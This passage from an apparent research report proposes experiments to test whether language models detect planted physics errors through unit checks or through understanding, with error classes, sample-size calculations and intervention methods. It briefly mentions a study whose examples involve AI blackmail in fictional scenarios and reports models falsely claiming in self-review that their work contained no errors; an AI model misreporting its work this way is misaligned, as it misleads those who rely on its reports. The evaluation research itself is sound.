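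*On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence* (2022) is more favourable to applying the same standard to machines. It applies de Regt and Dieks's criteria to science done with the help of AI and, ultimately, to artificial scientists. If understanding is an ability, a model that reliably recognises the consequences of a theory in new situations would have at least part of that ability, however the model acquired it. The reply about training would then only be a reason to ask for more evidence that the model has the ability.

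Textbooks describe how light spreads over a sphere as well as how to check a limiting case, and training rewards a model for writing either if it leads to a correct answer. A critic who discounts a limiting-case test because it could have come from textbooks and training should also discount the model's statement that gravity falls with the square of the distance.

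## How can a test tell checking from semantic reasoning?

A model's remarks about units and about the inverse-square law could both come from training, so a single correction is weak evidence of how the model found the error. A pattern across many errors can be stronger evidence. The design below is this report's own proposal, not an established method. It keeps the format of the Mars experiment but uses many problems and sorts the planted errors by what could expose them.

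### Four classes of planted error

| Class | What exposes the error | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Units | A unit check | Gravity above Mars as GM/(R_m + h) |
| Routine limit | A limit of a quantity that varies in the problem | GM/R_m², which does not weaken far from the planet |
| Unusual limit | A limit of a quantity that the problem holds fixed | GM/(R_m(R_m + h)), which becomes infinite if R_m shrinks to zero |
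| Situation | Only knowledge of what the formula describes | ½mr² as the moment of inertia of a hoop |

The moment of inertia measures how hard it is to change an object's rotation. It is the sum of each bit of mass times the square of its distance from the axis. All the mass of a thin hoop is at distance r from its centre, so the total is mr². A disk has mass all the way in to the centre, so the average squared distance is r²/2 and the total is ½mr². Both formulas have the same units, and both go to zero as m or r does.

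If the hoop rolls down a slope of angle θ without slipping, its acceleration is

a = g sin θ/(1 + I/(mr²))

where I is the moment of inertia. The correct I gives ½g sin θ and the planted one gives ⅔g sin θ. Both are zero on level ground. A solver could still expose the error with a limit, by imagining a disk with a hole that widens until only the rim is left. But the problem contains no hole, and a solver who thinks of adding one already knows what distinguishes a hoop from a disk.

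### What each hypothesis predicts

If a model depends on checks, it should detect errors most often in the units class, followed by the routine-limit, unusual-limit and situation classes. If it reasons from meaning, its detection rate should be roughly the same across the four classes, provided the errors are equally difficult. Qiu and colleagues similarly expect genuine reasoning to withstand every type of planted error and pseudo-genuine reasoning to withstand only some.

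Most models will probably do some of both. Suppose a model detects a share s of errors from their meaning, and checks independently expose a share c of the rest. Then

share detected = s + (1 − s)c

Checks can't help in the situation class, so a detection rate of 60% there means s = 0.6. If the same model detects 80% of the errors in the units class, then c = 0.5, and checks catch half of the errors it would otherwise miss. The independence assumption is doubtful, because a model may check units mainly when a formula already looks odd, as one of the Mars traces suggests.

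A level detection rate could also come from memory, since physics textbooks list the moment of inertia of a hoop. A follow-up question about half a hoop rotating about the centre of the original circle would help test this. All of the half's mass is still at distance r, so the answer is still mr², where m is now the mass of the half. A model that reasons from why the formula holds should get this right.

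Very strong models pose a different problem. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* reports that they now solve a broad range of well-defined textbook-style questions almost perfectly. A model that catches nearly every error in all four classes doesn't need unit checks for those problems, but it may still depend on them for harder ones, and its scores wouldn't show this.

### Making the errors equally difficult

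Unless errors are matched across classes, a falling detection rate might only mean that some classes contain errors that are harder to detect. In Nusrat's tests on radiation-treatment calculations, GPT-6 Luna detected 93% of the planted errors that changed the result by over 20%, but 64% of those that changed it by under 5%. Only 22 errors were that small. The model also missed 11 of 44 omitted factors, compared with 3 of 58 other errors in formulas.

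*Critical or Compliant?* (2025) found that omissions were the hardest flaws for both models and people to detect. Models caught 30–68% of them, compared with 70–94% of contradictions. Many errors that keep the units right omit a numerical factor, so a researcher could mistake a general difficulty with omissions for dependence on unit checks. Errors that keep the units right and errors that break them should therefore have a similar mix of omitted and altered terms, and should change the answers by similar amounts.

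Even within one class, some errors can be much harder for a model to overcome than others. In the Mars experiment, OpenAI's early reasoning model o1-preview reached the right answer 83% of the time when the pressure equation had gravity inverted, but only 9% of the time when gravity was missing its square. A unit check exposes both errors. If a test includes only a few errors per class, the choice of errors could determine the result.

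Before planting an error in an equation, researchers should ask the model for the correct equation and keep only problems where it nearly always answers correctly. If the model then misses the error, the reason is unlikely to be that it didn't know the equation. Researchers should also give the model correct partial solutions, as Qiu and colleagues did. Continuing from correct work lowered o1-preview's accuracy from 94% to 81% but raised DeepSeek-V3's from 66% to 93%, so the format affects scores. Correct solutions also reveal false alarms. In *Critical or Compliant?*, prompts that helped models find omissions also made them object more often to sound reasoning.

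### A minimal pair and a sample size

A test can avoid much of the matching by writing the same misunderstanding in two ways. The Mars problem gives an example, GM/(R_m + h) and GM/(R_m(R_m + h)). Both contain the same wrong power law and lead to a temperature that doesn't vary with height, but only the first has the wrong units. If a model catches that version much more often, the unit cue is probably helping.

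One objection is that the formula with the extra R_m looks contrived, which might draw attention to it. Written in terms of surface gravity, g₀ = GM/R_m², the formulas become g₀R_m²/(R_m + h) and g₀R_m/(R_m + h), and the second, which has the right units, is now the tidier one. If the version with the cue had an advantage in both notations, it would be hard to attribute that advantage to appearance.

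A single pair is still a single problem. To distinguish a detection rate p₁ of 80% from a rate p₂ of 60%, the number of problems needed in each class is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)]/(p₁ − p₂)² = 7.84 × 0.40/0.04 ≈ 78

The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level, and the 0.84 to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size. About 80 problems per class, or 320 in all, would be enough. Distinguishing 80% from 70% would take about 290 per class. Repeated attempts at the same problem don't count toward these totals.

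Paired tests can be more efficient. If a model caught the error only in the version with the cue in 22% of pairs, and only in the version without the cue in 2%, about 45 pairs would be enough to detect the difference.

### Noticing an error and acting on it

Scoring only the final answer would combine two abilities, so each response needs two marks:

| | Answer is right | Answer follows the error |
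|---|---|---|
| Model states the error | Open correction | Noticed but not acted on |
| Model does not state it | Silent correction | No sign of detection |

*RFEval* (2026) makes a similar distinction in its grading instructions. A flaw counts as identified only if later text explicitly refutes it, and a switch to different reasoning without comment counts as a silent correction.

The two marks can differ widely. *CausalT5k* (2026) tested five models on flawed causal arguments. The models named the flaw in 77–91% of cases, but in roughly half of all cases their final answer did not fit their own diagnosis. Llama 3.3 70B named the flaw in 91.2% of cases, but it both named the flaw and answered appropriately in only 41.7%. In a physics test scored by answers alone, a model like this would appear to miss most errors.

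A model's internal state may still reflect an error that the model neither states nor corrects. In one of Yuan and colleagues' tests, a small model gave its wrong solutions an average confidence of 4.55 out of 5, close to the 4.87 it gave its right ones. Yet a classifier could usually distinguish wrong solutions from right ones using the model's internal state.

The instructions can also affect the score. Running one version of the test that tells the model to continue the solution and another that tells it to look for mistakes would help show how much of a low score comes from deference. The twin pairs in Yang and Wang's engineering study isolate a related ability, rejecting impossible problems while still solving valid ones, but the wording of the status label also changed those results considerably.

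### Removing the units

Rewriting a problem in dimensionless variables removes the unit cue but keeps the physics. In the Mars problem, let x be the height in planetary radii and measure gravity as a multiple of its surface value. The correct formula becomes 1/(1 + x)², and both formulas in the minimal pair become 1/(1 + x). A model that relied on the unit cue should lose its advantage. It can still test the limits x → 0 and x → ∞, so the change separates unit checks from limiting-case tests.

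The rewriting also makes the algebra shorter and the notation less familiar, and either change could affect detection, so researchers should rewrite problems from all four classes. If detection fell by 20 points in the units class and by 5 in the others, only the extra 15 points would be evidence of dependence on units.

Physicists often simplify equations with natural units. *The role of unit systems in expressing and testing the laws* (2019) explains that these units set constants equal to one and treat them as dimensionless. Doing this for G alone would not remove the cue, because mass would then have the dimension L³T⁻² and a unit check would still reject M/(R_m + h) as an acceleration. Every quantity in the problem becomes a pure number only if M and R_m are also set to one.

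A model that is good at simple formulas can appear to use units. *Do Tabular Foundation Models Know Physics?* (2026) tested models that predict one column of a table from the others and receive only numbers. If the models used dimensional structure, their errors should depend on how many dimensionless groups the inputs can form. For every model, errors varied with the number of columns instead. One model had its largest lead on tasks with no dimensionless groups, but all 26 of those tasks were pure power laws, so it may just have been good at simple formulas.

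### Removing the check

Researchers can also leave the unit cue in the problem and remove the unit check from the trace. If the model corrects the error just as often, it did not need the written check.

Deleting the sentence isn't enough, because the model may write it again a few lines later. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, dealt with this by resampling. They had models continue many times from just before a sentence, and looked at the continuations in which similar content never reappeared. They also found that sentences written by hand or taken from other traces changed a model's decisions less than replacements the model had produced at that point itself. Their main examples concern blackmail in fictional scenarios, but the method would work for physics:

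effect of the check = P(correct | unit check in the trace) − P(correct | no unit check anywhere in the trace)

The comparison can mislead if the two groups of continuations differ in other ways. A model that has just recalled the inverse-square law has less reason to compare units and will probably get the right answer anyway. The comparison would then understate how much the check helps when the model has not recalled the law.

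Forbidding the check can fail or mislead the model. *Self-Verification Dilemma* (2026) describes inserting text into traces to stop models from rechecking their work. Firm statements that the matter was settled worked reliably, but weaker ones could provoke repeated attempts to check. A firm statement is also an assurance that the work is sound, which is false if the work contains a planted error. A fall in accuracy might then come from the false assurance instead of the missing check.

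Li and colleagues used a less invasive method, tracking the probability of the answer while the model wrote. In 314 solutions with 1,704 late steps that seemed to contribute nothing, the model's preferred answer never changed during those steps. But they had selected those steps for their lack of change. Traces with planted errors would be a fairer test because there would be errors for the checks to catch.

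### Removing a premise

In an early experiment, reported in *Exploring the Limits of Fine-grained LLM-based Physics Inference via Premise Removal Interventions*, Meadows, James and Freitas (2024) compiled 218 short derivations, mostly from electromagnetism and quantum mechanics. Each prompt contained some starting equations, called premises, and the equation to derive. They then left out one or two premises from derivations that had at least three, so the model had to supply the missing physics or find another derivation.

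Removing a second premise lowered GPT-4's score more than removing the first. On a 100-point measure of overlap with the reference derivation, it scored 79.7 with every premise, 73.8 with one missing and 58.9 with two missing. A valid derivation that took a different route would also overlap less, so the researchers checked 300 derivations by hand and found a similar decline in accuracy.

Meadows and colleagues concluded that the models largely ignored the physics and worked backwards from the goal. In one case, GPT-4, which predates reasoning models, had to express the spread of a particle's momentum as ⟨g|g⟩, the product of a quantum state with itself. It defined ⟨g| as the entire expression for the spread and |g⟩ as 1. The product and its units are correct, but neither factor is a quantum state. In a derivation of the law of refraction, GPT-4 set c sin θ₁ equal to n₁ sin θ₁, where c is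 the speed of light and n₁ is a pure number. A unit check would have exposed that error, so GPT-4 was not reliably checking units either.

A model that understands a derivation can still make errors when premises are missing, although Meadows and colleagues assume it should not. One of their sample prompts defines a function G(a) and asks for a proof that e^(G(a)) = 1. Without the definition, nobody could know what G is. A test of semantic reasoning should remove only premises that the situation implies, such as the inverse-square law in the Mars problem, and should not reveal the equation to be derived.

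Mishra and colleagues made the opposite change, adding a detail that a solver program had certified as irrelevant. This specifically tests whether a model can identify which quantities belong in a calculation, but the result can be misleading if the added number is close to the answer.

### Changing the law

Changing a physical law helps separate reasoning from memory, because the remembered formula is then wrong. Zhang (2026), in *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, gave Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro everyday descriptions of imaginary worlds. In one world, F = mv replaces F = ma, so a steady push produces a steady speed and an object stops as soon as the push ends. The models had to infer the rules from 12 observations, state them in usable form, predict new cases and review their own work.

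Only 6 of the 15 runs met every requirement, but 9 passed when judged on physics content alone. GPT-5.5 got the content right in all five of its runs, but three failed overall because their rules were redundant or poorly organised. Gemini 3.1 Pro reverted to F = ma in four of its five runs. Self-review was weak. In five of the six runs with a content error, the model reported that it had made none.

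No run passed in a harder world, where every measurable quantity loses 1% of its value per second. The models seem to have understood the new rule qualitatively, since they almost never got the direction of a change wrong, but they often used ordinary physics to calculate its size.

Zhang tested whether models can infer a law, whereas a planted-error test would give them the law. For the Mars problem, the stated law could be g = GMr₀/r³, where r is the distance from the planet's centre and r₀ is a fixed length, and the planted error could be the familiar GM/r². Both expressions have the right units and go to zero far from the planet. A model that reasons from the stated law should reject GM/r², while a model that relies on memory should accept it and might even "correct" GMr₀/r³. F = mv would not suit this test because mass times velocity does not have the units of force, so a unit check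 would reject the stated law itself.

Failure in a changed world can have other causes. A model may mistake the strange law for a typo. Zhang also banned words such as "friction", even when the model was denying that they applied, so a run could fail because of its wording. Unfamiliar scenes may also be hard in themselves. In *InPhyRe Discovers* (2025), models that answer questions about visual scenes also lost accuracy in an unusual scenario that broke no physical law. Each changed problem therefore needs an ordinary counterpart. *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (2026) includes such a control, a room with normal physics alongside 14 basic scenes that each change one law.

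### Looking inside the model

A probe is a simple classifier that predicts something from a model's internal state. Researchers could train one probe to predict whether a formula's units match and another to predict whether the formula fits the situation, then see which detects an error before the model flags it. This could reveal information that doesn't appear in the trace.

However, a model may hold information without using it. *Does Physics Live in the Activations?* (2026) tests this in video-generating models by changing the internal state as well as reading it. Pushing the state in the direction that the probe associated with rightward motion often made a ball roll right when it would otherwise have rolled left. An equivalent test for units would be to push the state towards "units match" and check whether the model stops objecting to GM/(R_m + h).

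*The Observer Effect in World Models* (2026) cautions that a probe that is too flexible may itself approximate the physics instead of measuring what the model represents. A units probe might learn to count exponents, so researchers should test it on formulas with different symbols. Such a shortcut would be harder to use on the hoop problem, because whether ½mr² is wrong depends on a word earlier in the problem, not on anything in the formula.
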